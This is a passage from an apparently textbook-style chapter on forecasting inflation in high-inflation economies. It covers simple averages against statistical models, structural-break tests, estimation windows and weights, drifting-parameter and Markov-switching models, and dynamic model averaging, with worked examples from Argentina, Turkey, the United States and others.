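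The correction formula in Duncan and Martínez-García's working paper has a problem at long horizons. It corrects a forecast for 12 quarters ahead using the model's error in the eleventh quarter, which nobody could know when making the forecast. If they applied the formula literally, the corrected models had an unfair advantage, so the autoregressions' narrow lead is weak evidence against the average.

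The average also did better at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall. Its median success rate was 58% at one quarter and 66% to 68% at longer horizons, compared with 57% to 59% for the rivals. With corrections, the rivals' rate fell to 44% at one quarter but rose to about 70% at longer horizons. These rates should be compared with a higher benchmark than the 50% expected from random guesses. If inflation were pure noise around a fixed mean, a quarter of very high inflation would usually be followed by a lower one, and a four-quarter average would predict the direction correctly about 71% of the time.

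The success rates are more useful for showing what went wrong with the rival models. Eight quarters ahead in Mexico, the three autoregressions were right only 32% of the time, and almost all their forecasts pointed in the same direction. Models trained on Mexico's high inflation of the 1980s and 1990s would have produced this pattern of errors if they kept forecasting a return to the old level.

The model with drifting coefficients beat the four-quarter average in nine countries one quarter ahead, but in none at 4, 8 or 12 quarters. Combining forecasts helped more. The mean of all nine rival forecasts was slightly better than the four-quarter average one quarter ahead, with a median ratio of 1.02, and came within 7% of it at 12 quarters. Combining cancels errors that differ between models, but not the error from an outdated mean that most of them share.

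Duncan and Martínez-García also varied the length of the average. The four-quarter average usually beat the last-value forecast. Eight quarters did better still, but 12 and 16 did worse. The gain from eight quarters agrees with the σ²/k rule when inflation is fairly steady. Eight quarters would be a risky choice in a surge, because a longer average takes longer to catch up.

### How much depends on falling inflation

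In all 14 countries, average inflation was lower in 2003–16 than in 1991–2002. The models were therefore fitted to high inflation and tested on mostly lower inflation. The next table compares the size of the fall with the average's performance against the iterated autoregression when forecasting 12 quarters ahead.

| Country | Average inflation, 1991–2002 (%) | Average inflation, 2003–16 (%) | RMSPE ratio, 12 quarters |
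|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 15.5 | 3.0 | 0.001 |
| Mexico | 16.1 | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| Colombia | 17.3 | 4.6 | 0.30 |
| Hungary | 17.4 | 3.9 | 0.43 |
| Chile | 7.7 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| Turkey | 72.7 | 9.1 | 0.49 |
| Philippines | 7.4 | 4.4 | 0.54 |
| China | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.59 |
| Nigeria | 28.8 | 12.2 | 0.70 |
| South Africa | 8.7 | 5.4 | 0.80 |
| Indonesia | 14.6 | 6.7 | 0.96 |
| India | 8.1 | 6.9 | 1.06 |
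| Malaysia | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.10 |
| Thailand | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.17 |

The four-quarter average was more accurate than the autoregression in the eleven countries where average inflation fell by about 3 points or more, and less accurate in the three where it fell by less than 1.5 points. This pattern would be expected if the average did better because of location shifts. The study provides limited evidence about high inflation, because most of its test forecasts come from years when a large downward shift was already over and inflation was low. An adaptable forecast has its greatest advantage over a model with an old mean in such years.

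Duncan and Martínez-García prefer an explanation based on credibility. They found that the average did best in countries with high inflation in the 1980s, with a correlation of −0.74 between its relative RMSPE and median inflation in that decade. They infer that people in these countries did not trust their central banks and based their expectations on past inflation. But the countries with the highest inflation in the 1980s also had the most room for it to fall, so we can't separate the two explanations with 14 observations.

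When they dropped the 1980s from the data, the four-quarter average still came first, but the other models improved. This supports the location-shift explanation, since the shorter sample contains less of the old high inflation. Peru's hyperinflation affects the overall result less than its extreme ratios suggest. Without Peru, the median ratio for the iterated autoregression at 12 quarters would be 0.59 instead of 0.56.

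Turkey, which had by far the highest inflation of the 14 countries in 1991–2002, is not among the strongest cases for the average. The average roughly halved the RMSPE of the iterated autoregression at long horizons, but its lead of 2% to 11% over the VARs and the time-varying model at 12 quarters was not statistically significant. Two earlier studies also tested the average on Turkish data, and neither found it the best method. One, which tested forecasts for only seven quarters in 2009–11, favoured a Bayesian VAR and combined forecasts. The other, which also covered Brazil, favoured models that included survey expectations.

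### The average against professional forecasters

For 12 of the countries, Duncan and Martínez-García could compare the average with Consensus Forecasts, a commercial survey of professional forecasters, over periods that began in 2006 or later and ended in 2016. The ratios below again have the average's RMSPE in the numerator, so a ratio above 1 means the professionals were more accurate.

| | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 6 quarters |
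|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly inflation, median of 12 countries | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Year-on-year inflation, median of 12 countries | 1.96 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| Quarterly inflation, Turkey | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Year-on-year inflation, Turkey | 1.58 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The professionals did as well or better in most countries, and Duncan and Martínez-García suggest that judgement helped them recognise structural shifts. The clear exception was Turkey, where the average's RMSPE for year-on-year inflation six quarters ahead was 43% lower than the professionals'. Turkish forecasters may have been expecting disinflation that did not arrive, as they did again in 2026, but the study reports the size of the errors and not their sign.

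The professionals' large lead on year-on-year inflation one quarter ahead partly reflects how the annual rate is calculated. Three of the four quarters in next quarter's annual rate have already happened, so a forecaster who uses them has to predict only one. The simple method instead averages the last four annual rates, which brings in data up to seven quarters old. Most of the statistical models also beat the simple method at this task, in 12 of the 14 countries on average. A forecaster of twelve-month inflation in Argentina or Turkey should therefore apply the simple methods to monthly or quarterly rates and calculate the annual rate from those.

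### Where simple forecasts lose

Simple forecasts can gain or lose an advantage within a few years in the same country. *Beating Random Walk* (Huseynov, Ahmadov and Adigozalov, 2015) tested models of monthly inflation in Azerbaijan during and after its oil boom. Its "random walk" assumes an unchanged price level, or zero inflation, so its second benchmark, average inflation over the last 12 months, is closer to the methods in this section. The table divides each model's RMSPE by that of the 12-month average, so figures below 1 mean the model was more accurate than the average.

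| Model | 2006–10, 1 month | 2006–10, 18 months | 2010–14, 1 month | 2010–14, 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| Bayesian VAR, 30 variables | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| Time-varying VAR, 4 variables | 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

During the boom, inflation was persistent and most models beat the average. After 2010 it became much less volatile and, according to Huseynov and colleagues, behaved like unpredictable noise. That explains why the models lost their advantage, but not why they fell further behind at longer horizons. An outdated mean would produce that pattern, since the models were estimated on data from the boom. The time-varying VAR avoided this problem, though its forecasts explained almost none of the monthly movements in inflation.

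The models would probably have forecast less accurately in real time, because Huseynov and his co-authors chose the number of lags that gave each model the lowest RMSPE in the test period, using data a forecaster would not yet have had.

Recent studies of lower-inflation economies also find that repeating the last observed value gives the best forecast at short horizons. In *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), this forecast had the lowest RMSPE of any method one quarter ahead, at 0.94 points, but was less accurate than machine-learning models four quarters ahead. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) reports that it performed "surprisingly well" for the United States and the euro area. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Gao, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) found that a UK forecast built from individual shop prices beat a benchmark using past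 inflation alone, but only in the volatile years after 2020.

Both simple forecasts lag when inflation keeps accelerating. If annualised inflation rises by 10 points every quarter, the last-value forecast is 10 points too low one quarter ahead and the four-quarter average is 25 points too low. A year ahead, the errors are 40 and 55 points. Differencing does better because it projects part of the latest rise forward, but it overshoots when the acceleration stops.

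In Argentina, the more accurate of two simple forecasts changed between 2024 and 2025. One repeats the previous year's twelve-month inflation rate, which in logarithms is the same as forecasting the average of the last four quarters. The other compounds the latest monthly rate over a year. For 2024, repeating the twelve-month rate gave a forecast that was far too high, but compounding the monthly rate, which came from the month of the devaluation, gave a much worse one of more than 1,400%. For 2025, compounding the monthly rate gave less than 43%, much closer to the outcome of 31.5% than the previous year's 118%.

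## Choosing which past data to learn from

The last-value forecast uses a single month of data, while a stable-parameter model normally uses every month on record. Forecasters who want something in between can search for the latest structural break and estimate their model only on the data since then, or they can give recent months more weight. They can also use data from an older episode that resembles the present.

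### How tests find a break

The oldest test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, needs a date. The forecaster estimates the model on the whole sample, then separately on the data before and after that date. Two separate equations always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. With S for a sum of squared errors, k for the number of coefficients and n for the number of observations, the statistic is:

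F = [(S_all − S_before − S_after) / k] / [(S_before + S_after) / (n − 2k)]

A test for a structural break at a chosen date is valid only if the date comes from outside the data, such as the day a government abandons an exchange-rate peg. A forecaster who picks the month in which inflation seems to have jumped will often find a break where none exists.

Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, showed how to test for a break when its date is unknown. The researcher computes the test statistic for every candidate date and takes the largest value. Because the largest of many values is often high by chance, the threshold must be higher than for a known date. For a single coefficient tested at the 5% level, it rises from about 3.8 to just under 9.

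Possible break dates close to either end of the sample leave too few observations on one side. Andrews recommends excluding 15% of the sample at each end when the researcher has no better information, according to Stata's manual entry for *estat sbsingle*. In 20 years of monthly data, that rules out the last 36 months. In early December 2026, a forecaster applying this rule to 20 years of Argentine data could not yet date a break to the devaluation of December 2023.

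In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Five breaks can divide 240 months in about 6.2 billion ways, but every division is a combination of stretches from the same set of 28,920. The computer measures the model's fit once on each stretch and then finds the best combination. *sysbreak*, which does this for several equations at once, recommends that each regime cover at least 10% to 20% of the sample. With 20 years of data, that minimum is two to four years, so an episode as short as Argentina's hyperinflation of 1989–90 cannot form its own regime.

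Step-indicator saturation sets no minimum length for the period between breaks. A step indicator is a variable that equals 1 up to a certain month and 0 afterwards, so its coefficient measures a shift in the level at that date. The method starts with one indicator for every month. No regression can estimate as many coefficients as it has observations, so the software adds the indicators in blocks, keeps the significant ones from each, and then selects again among those.

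Castle, Doornik and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation*, tested a simple version of the method on simulated series of 100 observations with no breaks. At the 1% significance level, it kept about 1.3% of the indicators, or roughly one false shift per series. Real shifts are hard to detect at first because neighbouring indicators overlap almost completely, so each coefficient compares only one month with the next. A shift must then be 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise to have a 50% chance of being significant. Once the software removes the irrelevant indicators, the remaining coefficient compares the average before the shift with the average after it, which is much more precise.

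### How many months a test needs

The power of these methods depends on the number of observations on each side of the break. For a shift in the mean at a known date, with n₁ months before it, n₂ months after it and noise with standard deviation σ, the expected t-ratio (the estimated shift divided by its standard error) is:

(shift / σ) × √[n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)]

With no months after the break, the formula gives zero. The table assumes 20 months before the break and noise of 2 points.

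| Months since the break | Expected t-ratio, shift of 4 points | Chance of detection at 5% level | Chance of detection at 0.1% level | Chance of detection at 5% level, shift of 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 9% | 7% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 77% | 28% | 8% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 95% | 64% | 11% |
| 8 | 4.8 | Over 99% | 93% | 16% |

A forecaster who has to search for the break date needs a strict significance level to avoid false breaks, and so has to wait longer. The small shift would stay hard to detect even after decades. Its expected t-ratio can never exceed 1.8, because 20 months of pre-break data are too few to measure the old mean precisely.

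### A better fit and worse forecasts

Finding the breaks does not guarantee better forecasts. Castle and colleagues estimated a one-lag autoregression for monthly British GDP from January 2019 to December 2020, a period that includes the first covid lockdowns. They used it to forecast each month from January 2021 to June 2022 one month ahead. This plain model fitted the lockdown period very badly but forecast well. They then added indicators selected at the 0.1% significance level, keeping four step indicators and three single-month indicators, all in 2020. The standard deviation of the model's in-sample errors fell to 0.2%, close to its level in the calm years before the pandemic, but the forecasts were far worse than the plain model's.

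The plain model did well because unmodelled shifts push estimated persistence towards one, which keeps forecasts close to the latest figure. The model with indicators had nine coefficients for two years of monthly data, so it may have fitted noise. But Castle and her co-authors first suspected that persistence had changed. If it had, a step would be the wrong way to describe the break.

They examined this in simulations of 45 observations each, with a temporary break from the 31st to the 40th observation. The table gives the one-period-ahead RMSPE for shocks with a standard deviation of 1.

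| What changed during the break | Plain autoregression | With detected steps | With steps and changes in persistence | Plain autoregression, differenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, from 0.9 to 0.5 | 2.45 | 3.45 | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| Intercept, from 5 to 1 | 1.81 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.37 |

When persistence changed, the procedure found the start of the break in every sample and its end in 84% of them. Its forecasts were still worse than if it had ignored the break, because it modelled the change in persistence as a step. Differencing was equally accurate in both cases and required no search for breaks.

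Real data gave mixed results. In a model of British unemployment since 1862, adding steps reduced the RMSPE for later years only from 0.67 to 0.65 points. Replacing the step in 1974 with a change in persistence reduced it to 0.40. For GDP, dropping all the steps and marking only two or three months of spring 2020 as exceptional improved the forecasts, while allowing persistence to change did not fix them. Castle and her co-authors conclude that modelling "can often require judgement", since a purely statistical search had not led them to that solution.

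### When old data are worth keeping

A forecaster who knows the date of a break might still do better to use some data from before it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) explain in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that old data bias the estimates towards the old regime but also reduce the noise from having few new observations.

Suppose a forecaster estimates average inflation from 20 months before a break and 4 months after it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The mean squared errors of the estimated average are:

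- all 24 months: (20/24 × shift)² + 2²/24
- last 4 months only: 2²/4

With a shift of 4 points, the full sample gives 11.3 and the last four months give 1. With a shift of 0.8 points, the full sample is better, giving 0.6 while the last four months still give 1. The two are equal at a shift of about 1.1 points, where the expected t-ratio is exactly one.

Keeping old data after a large shift does more harm than dropping it after a small one. Next month's shock adds another 4 to the mean squared error of any forecast. Including this shock, the RMSPE after the large shift is 3.9 points with the full sample and 2.2 without the old data. After the small shift, keeping the old data reduces the RMSPE only from 2.24 to 2.15. A forecaster who suspects a large shift but is not sure should therefore lean towards recent data.

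Changes in volatility also matter, and they are often large under high inflation. If the noise rises from 2 to 6 points at the break, as it might in an outbreak of inflation, four new months give a poor estimate of the new level, and discarding the old data reduces the error only if the shift exceeds 3.5 points. After a stabilisation, discarding the old data can help even without a shift. If the noise falls from 6 points to 2, the full sample gives a mean squared error of at least 1.3, while the last four months alone give 1.

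These figures assume that the forecaster knows the date of the break. If the date is uncertain, discarding old data helps less, so the break has to be larger to be worth modelling. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) develops a test of whether a break is large enough. In a large set of macroeconomic series, the paper finds that breaks that matter for forecasting are much rarer than standard tests indicate.

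### Windows and weights

Several methods don't require the forecaster to know when the break happened. With a rolling window, the forecaster always estimates the model on only the most recent data, say the latest 12 months. With declining weights, the forecaster uses all the data but gives each month a fixed percentage less weight than the month after it. The forecaster can also estimate the model on many windows of different lengths and average the forecasts.

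The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated average for each of these methods over the same 24 months. The last row shows the best possible combination of old and new data, which requires knowing the date and size of the shift.

| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 months | 0.17 | 0.61 | 2.94 | 11.28 |
| Last 4 months | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
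| Rolling window of 12 months | 0.33 | 0.62 | 2.11 | 7.44 |
| Average over windows of 4 to 24 months | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1.85 | 6.61 |
| Weights that decline by 20% a month | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.11 | 3.10 |
| Best possible weights | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Averaging over windows beats the 12-month window in every column, and it beats both the full sample and the last four months when the shift is small. After a large shift it is much better than the full sample but still poor, because most of the windows contain mainly old data. Declining weights are the safest choice here, though a slower rate of decline would do better with no shift and worse with a large one.

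*Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives the best weights for two kinds of change. If the parameters change continuously, the weights should decline almost exponentially. After a sudden break, all observations within a regime should have the same weight. In the example, each new month should count about four times as much as each old one if the shift is 0.8 points, and about 80 times as much if it is 4 points.

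Pesaran and Timmermann also proposed cross-validation. The forecaster sets aside the latest part of the sample, tries every possible starting date for the estimation, and keeps the one that would have forecast that part best. In simulations with 100 to 200 observations, no method forecast best in every case. Estimating the break date first usually worked best when breaks were large, but methods that skipped this step did better when breaks were small. Even large breaks were difficult to date. When the break came at observation 75 of 100, the estimated date averaged 62, so samples meant to contain only data from after the break also included some from before it.

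However, these simulations kept the long-run mean constant and changed only the slopes or the variance, so they are a weak guide to location shifts. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared methods on 60 real macroeconomic series and also found that none consistently forecast best when there were breaks. Explicit models of the break process helped in many cases, but simple methods such as rolling windows also often did well.

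### Reaching back to a similar episode

All these methods favour recent data, which is a mistake if the economy is returning to an earlier regime. Pesaran and Timmermann note that when parameters change and then change back, early data can be more useful than recent data. Stevanović used this idea to forecast American inflation in 2021, treating the oil shocks of the 1970s as the earlier regime.

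His basic model predicts monthly inflation from the previous month's inflation and the previous month's shock. He estimated it on data from 1960 to December 2020, as published in January 2021, and forecast all twelve months of 2021 without updating. He then adjusted it in four ways:

- a correction from one episode, which adds the errors that the model would have made from February 1978 to January 1979
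- an average correction, which uses the errors from all 96 starting months between 1973 and 1980
- re-estimation of the whole model on 1973–1980
- weights that favour months in which oil prices were rising about as fast as in December 2020

The table compares the forecasts with actual inflation, which averaged 6.93% at an annual rate. The last column uses his monthly forecasts.

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 (%) | RMSPE of the monthly forecasts (points) |
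|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 3.52 | 4.3 |
| Correction from 1978–79 | 6.83 | 3.3 |
| Average correction | 5.00 | 3.2 |
| Re-estimated on 1973–1980 | 6.19 | 2.4 |
| Weighted by oil prices | 7.82 | 2.4 |

The average corrected forecast of 6.83% was nearly perfect in large part because monthly errors cancelled out. The corrected forecast was 8.3% for August, when inflation was 3.4%, and 4.7% for October, when inflation was 11.5%. Re-estimation gave a less accurate average but clearly better monthly forecasts.

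Stevanović dates the forecasts to December 2020, but he first used the analogy in May 2021, when monthly inflation had already reached an annual rate above 7%. He also says he chose 1978–79 because it resembled conditions in early 2021, which nobody could have known in December 2020. One of the warning signs he cites, the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure, did not exist until January 2022, although much of the underlying data existed earlier.

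The correction depends heavily on the choice of episode. Starting months between September 1977 and April 1979 give forecasts of 6% to 8%, but those in 1974 and 1975 give forecasts of negative inflation, because a recession brought inflation down in that episode. The average correction avoids this choice but closes only 43% of the gap between the unadjusted forecast and the outcome. Re-estimation is less sensitive to the choice of period. Of 56 windows that Stevanović tried, 34 gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. But the 1973–1980 window gave 6.19% in one software package and 7.69% in another.

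He reports similar gains for eight other American price indices. These add little independent evidence, because they cover the same year and the same shock. A test on 1979, using the first oil shock as the template, is more informative. Inflation averaged 12.5% that year, and the unadjusted forecast was 8.0%. The correction from 1973 gave 12.9%, re-estimation on 1973–75 gave 9.1%, and the oil-price weights gave 7.7%, which was worse than no adjustment. Only the correction came close, but its monthly forecasts jumped from 4% in July to 26% in August.

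Both tests cover years in which inflation surged. Judging the method also requires knowing how often the 1970s would have looked relevant in years when inflation did not surge. The correction would have made the forecast about 3.3 percentage points too high in any year when the unadjusted model was right. A forecaster who gave the analogy a one-in-four chance of holding could have applied a quarter of the correction, but the forecast for 2021 would then have been only 4.3%.

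High-inflation countries have more past episodes to draw on, but these can imply very different forecasts. In December 2023, an Argentine forecaster might have looked at inflation in the calendar year after earlier stabilisation programmes. If those monthly rates had recurred in 2024, prices would have risen by about 20% (Israel's 1985 programme), 22% (Brazil's Real Plan), 82% (Argentina's Austral Plan) or 362% (Brazil's Cruzado Plan). Actual inflation was 118%. To choose among these precedents, the forecaster would have had to judge whether the new programme would last, which was already the hard part of the forecast.

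### Leaving out the crisis years

Stevanović re-estimated his model on the crisis years alone, but many forecasters leave such years out. In *Different Approaches to Inflation Forecasting in Argentina*, Basco, Blanco and colleagues (2015) started their monthly data in January 2004 to avoid the crisis of 2001 and the devaluation of January 2002. They argue that linear models are only local approximations to a complicated process, so it may be impossible to build one that works in all conditions, especially in a country as unstable as Argentina.

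They first estimated five models on data from 2004–10, then used rolling windows to forecast inflation from 2011 to March 2015. A VAR of inflation, money growth, the exchange rate, the interest rate and the output gap was the most accurate at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. All the models with several variables beat a one-lag autoregression. This ranking may not hold in a crisis, because neither the estimation nor the test period included one on the scale of 2002.

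Forecasters have good reason to leave out a few extreme months, because those months can determine all the coefficients in a least-squares regression. In the British GDP example, marking the first months of the pandemic as exceptional had about the same effect as dropping them and worked better than modelling them as a series of breaks.

Crises recur in Argentina, so a sample that excludes them will understate average inflation and make forecast intervals too narrow. If prices rise 0.5% in a normal month and 10% in one month out of every 60, leaving out the extreme months lowers the estimated average by 0.16 percentage points a month, or about 1.9 points a year.

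Dropping 2002 also removes the best evidence on how prices respond to a very large devaluation. The dollar's largest monthly rise in the 2004–15 sample was less than a third, far smaller than its rise in December 2023. A forecaster could estimate normal inflation from the calm years and the response to a large devaluation from the crisis years, but 2002 would have been a poor guide to that response in 2023. Its pass-through of 0.28, applied to the 2023 devaluation, implies that prices would rise about 24% by the end of the first year. Prices rose 25.5% in December 2023 alone, though part of that was inflation already under way.

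## Models with changing parameters

A forecaster can build parameter change into the model and estimate it, rather than choose an estimation window that fixes in advance how quickly old data lose their influence. In a time-varying-parameter model, the coefficients drift a little every period, while in a Markov-switching model they jump between a few sets of values. Many recent models also let the size of the shocks change.

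### A drifting mean

The simplest time-varying-parameter model has only one parameter, the mean of inflation, which takes a random step each month:

π(t) = μ(t) + ε(t)
μ(t) = μ(t−1) + η(t)

The noise ε lasts one month, while η changes the mean permanently. The forecaster sees only their combined effect on inflation. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, divides each surprise between the two. It repeats four steps every month:

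1. Use the latest estimate of the mean as the forecast.
2. Add the variance of η to the uncertainty about the mean, because the mean may have moved.
3. Divide this uncertainty by the sum of itself and the variance of the noise. The result is the gain.
4. Move the estimate by the gain times the forecast error, and reduce the uncertainty by the same percentage.

Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and the drift a variance of 0.1. The estimated mean is 2%, with an uncertainty of 0.27. In step 2 the uncertainty rises to 0.37, so the gain is 0.37 / 1.37, or 27%. If inflation turns out to be 6%, the estimate rises to 3.1% and the uncertainty falls back to 0.27, so the gain is the same the following month.

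In the long run the gain depends only on q, the ratio of drift variance to noise variance:

gain = [√(q² + 4q) − q] / 2

The table shows how much of a 4-point shift in the mean the forecast still misses. The last column shows how much accuracy a forecaster using the same gain loses, relative to one who knows the mean, if the mean never moves.

| Ratio of drift to noise | Gain | Still missed after 3 observations (points) | Still missed after 12 (points) | Increase in RMSPE if the mean is constant |
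|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 1.6 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 20% |

This is the same rule that Cagan used for expectations, except that the forecaster derives the gain from the data. This is also a weakness, because the mean hardly moves in a calm sample, so the estimated ratio is close to zero and the model will adjust slowly when the mean does shift. A forecaster who estimated the ratio on Argentine data from the 1990s would have started 2002 with a very low gain. The gain also does not depend on the size of the surprise, so the estimate moves by the same percentage of the error whether inflation is 1 point or 20 points above the forecast.

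### Several drifting coefficients

The same method works for a full forecasting equation:

π(t+1) = a(t) + b(t)π(t) + k(t)d(t) + error

Each coefficient now follows its own random walk, and the filter divides each forecast error among them. If all three are equally uncertain, each moves in proportion to the predictor it multiplies. Suppose inflation is 2% and the currency falls by 20% in one month, and inflation the next month is far above the forecast. Nearly 99% of the correction then comes through k, the response to depreciation. If average inflation has in fact risen for some other reason, the correction has gone to the wrong coefficient and almost disappears from the forecast once the currency is stable.

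Drifting coefficients can also move in the wrong direction. Stevanović tested an autoregression with four lags whose coefficients could drift from January 2020. Using data up to December 2020, its forecasts for American inflation in 2021 averaged 1.7%. His basic model with fixed coefficients averaged 3.5%, and actual inflation was 6.9%. The low inflation of 2020 had pulled the drifting coefficients down just before inflation surged. When he updated the model every month during 2021 and forecast only one month ahead, its average forecast rose to 4.9%.

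Charts of drifting coefficients usually overstate how well the method forecasts, because each month's value is estimated from the whole sample, including later data. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a textbook, shows this with simulated data in which a coefficient drops from 0.45 to 0.10 at a single date. The estimated path spreads the drop over about ten years on either side, so the coefficient seems to start falling long before the break. A forecaster at the time would not have seen this early decline. The textbook describes drift, breaks and recurring regimes as different prior beliefs about how coefficients change, and treats the choice between them as an economic judgement before a statistical one.

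### Changing volatility

In 2007 James Stock and Mark Watson let both variances in the drifting-mean model change over time:

π(t) = μ(t) + σ₁(t) × ε(t)
μ(t) = μ(t−1) + σ₂(t) × η(t)

The logarithms of the variances also follow random walks. When the mean becomes more volatile relative to the noise, the gain rises and the forecast reacts faster to new data. Since 1984, temporary noise has played a larger part in American inflation, so the best forecast has relied less on the latest figure.

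A single forecast error is not enough to distinguish a temporary rise in inflation from a change in its mean. With an estimated mean of 2% and a gain of 27%, an inflation figure of 6% raises the forecast to 3.1%. The next error is −1.1 percentage points if the rise was temporary and inflation returns to 2%, but +2.9 points if the mean has moved to 6%. Errors that keep the same sign are evidence that the mean is moving faster, while errors that alternate in sign are evidence of noise.

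Another way to handle extreme months is to assume that large shocks are more common than under a normal distribution, so that an extreme figure has less influence on the estimates. Delle Monache and Petrella (2016), in *Adaptive models and heavy tails with an application to inflation forecasting*, found that this assumption improved forecasts of American inflation and made the stated probabilities more reliable. In a simple version of such a model (a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom), the 4-point surprise moves the estimated mean by 0.3 points instead of 1.1. The smaller adjustment is useful if the surprise comes from a one-off tariff increase. If the shift is lasting, however, the forecast is still 3.0 points too low after three months, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary filter.

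A recent model from Turkey's central bank combines these features. In *A New Method for Measuring Underlying Inflation in Türkiye*, Capan, Gulveren and Ozsevinc (2026) estimate a common trend from several components of the price index, allowing for changing volatility and, separately, for outliers. They report that it forecasts better than other measures at horizons beyond three months. The trend fell from 3.9 in October 2023 to 2.2 in June 2025. If these are monthly percentage rates, as their size suggests, they annualise to about 58% and 30%. Inflation ended 2025 at 30.9%, so the June trend was closer to the outcome than the bank's official figure of 24%.

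Changing volatility matters even more for the range around a forecast, such as the 15% to 21% for the end of 2026 that Turkey's central bank published in February and abandoned in May. Suppose the trend in monthly inflation typically moves by 0.2 points a month and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Each change in the trend affects every later month, so the uncertainty builds up quickly. From February to December, a 90% interval for the year's inflation would extend about 9 points on either side of the central forecast and a 70% interval about 6 points, compared with only 3 points for the bank's range. *Inflation Risk Forecasting in Brazil* (2025) finds that the probabilities Brazil's central bank publishes also systematically understate the uncertainty about inflation.

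### Switching between regimes

James Hamilton's Markov-switching model, published in 1989, suits economies that move abruptly between a few recurring states. The version Stevanović used for inflation has two:

π(t) = a(s) + ρ(s)π(t−1) + σ(s)ε(t), where s = 1 or 2

The intercept, persistence and volatility all depend on the regime, s. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the forecaster works with the probability of being in each one. The probability of moving from one regime to the other in any month is fixed.

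Suppose that monthly inflation averages 2% in the low regime, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 8% in the high regime, with a standard deviation of 3. To keep the arithmetic short, there is no persistence within a regime. The economy has a 2% chance of leaving the low regime each month and a 10% chance of leaving the high one. Last month the probability of the high regime was 1%. Before the new figure arrives, it becomes:

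0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%

Inflation is then 5%. This is one standard deviation below the mean of the high regime and three above the mean of the low one. It is therefore about 18 times as likely under the high regime as under the low one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the high regime rise from 0.03 to 0.54, a probability of 35%. The table shows the same calculation for slightly different figures, along with the forecast from a drifting mean with a gain of 27%.

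| Inflation this month (%) | Probability of the high regime | Next month's forecast, Markov-switching (%) | Next month's forecast, drifting mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 35% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 96% | 7.2 | 3.1 |

After a single month of 6% inflation, the Markov-switching forecast is almost at the mean of the high regime. It can move so fast because the forecaster already knows that mean. But with these switching probabilities, the economy spends one-sixth of its time in the high regime, so long-range forecasts always return to 3%. Even after the 6% figure, the forecast for twelve months ahead is only 4.0%. Because the regime means and switching probabilities are fixed, a Markov-switching model still has an equilibrium mean and is vulnerable to a location shift.

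### Regimes that are rare or missing

If inflation jumps to 20% a month and stays there, the probability of the high regime rises to almost 100%, and the forecast for the next month is 7.4%. The forecast remains 7.4% for as long as inflation stays at 20%, because the model has no regime with a higher mean. Re-estimation would eventually add one, but only after several months at the new level. Before the first such month, the data contain no information about the missing regime's mean or the chance of entering it.

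A regime that has occurred only once is almost as difficult. If an economy has left the low regime once in 240 months, the estimated probability of doing so is about 0.4% a month, or 5% over a year. But with only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of leaving within a year runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

The American inflation of 2021 was a milder case, since the sample began in 1960 and included the high inflation of the 1970s. Stevanović's Markov-switching model nevertheless gave an average forecast of 3.3% for the year, because decades of low inflation had reduced the probability of the high regime to almost zero. Its forecasts stayed at around 3% to 4% even when it was re-estimated every month from January to September. The model was also erratic across price indices, with an average forecast of 11.2% for the index of personal consumption expenditures, where the outcome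 was 6.0%, and 2.2% for consumer prices excluding food and energy, where the outcome was 5.3%.

One possible improvement is to let the probability of a parameter shift depend on predictors that the forecaster can project, as Perron and a co-author (2018) do in a model whose parameters jump at random dates. For a country with a currency peg, falling reserves would be an obvious predictor. But estimating such a link requires several past shifts, and most countries have had only a few.

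### Shifting weight between models

A forecaster who can't choose between these models can combine them and let the weights change. Adrian Raftery and colleagues devised dynamic model averaging in 2010 to control a steel mill, and Gary Koop and Dimitris Korobilis applied it to American inflation two years later. Each model starts with a probability. Every month, the forecaster multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the actual outcome under that model, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The combined forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities.

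With this rule alone, a model that did well for decades would keep most of the weight long after it had stopped forecasting well. The method therefore discounts past performance by a "forgetting factor". With a monthly factor of 0.99, performance two years ago counts 79% as much as the latest month's, and with 0.95 it counts 29% as much.

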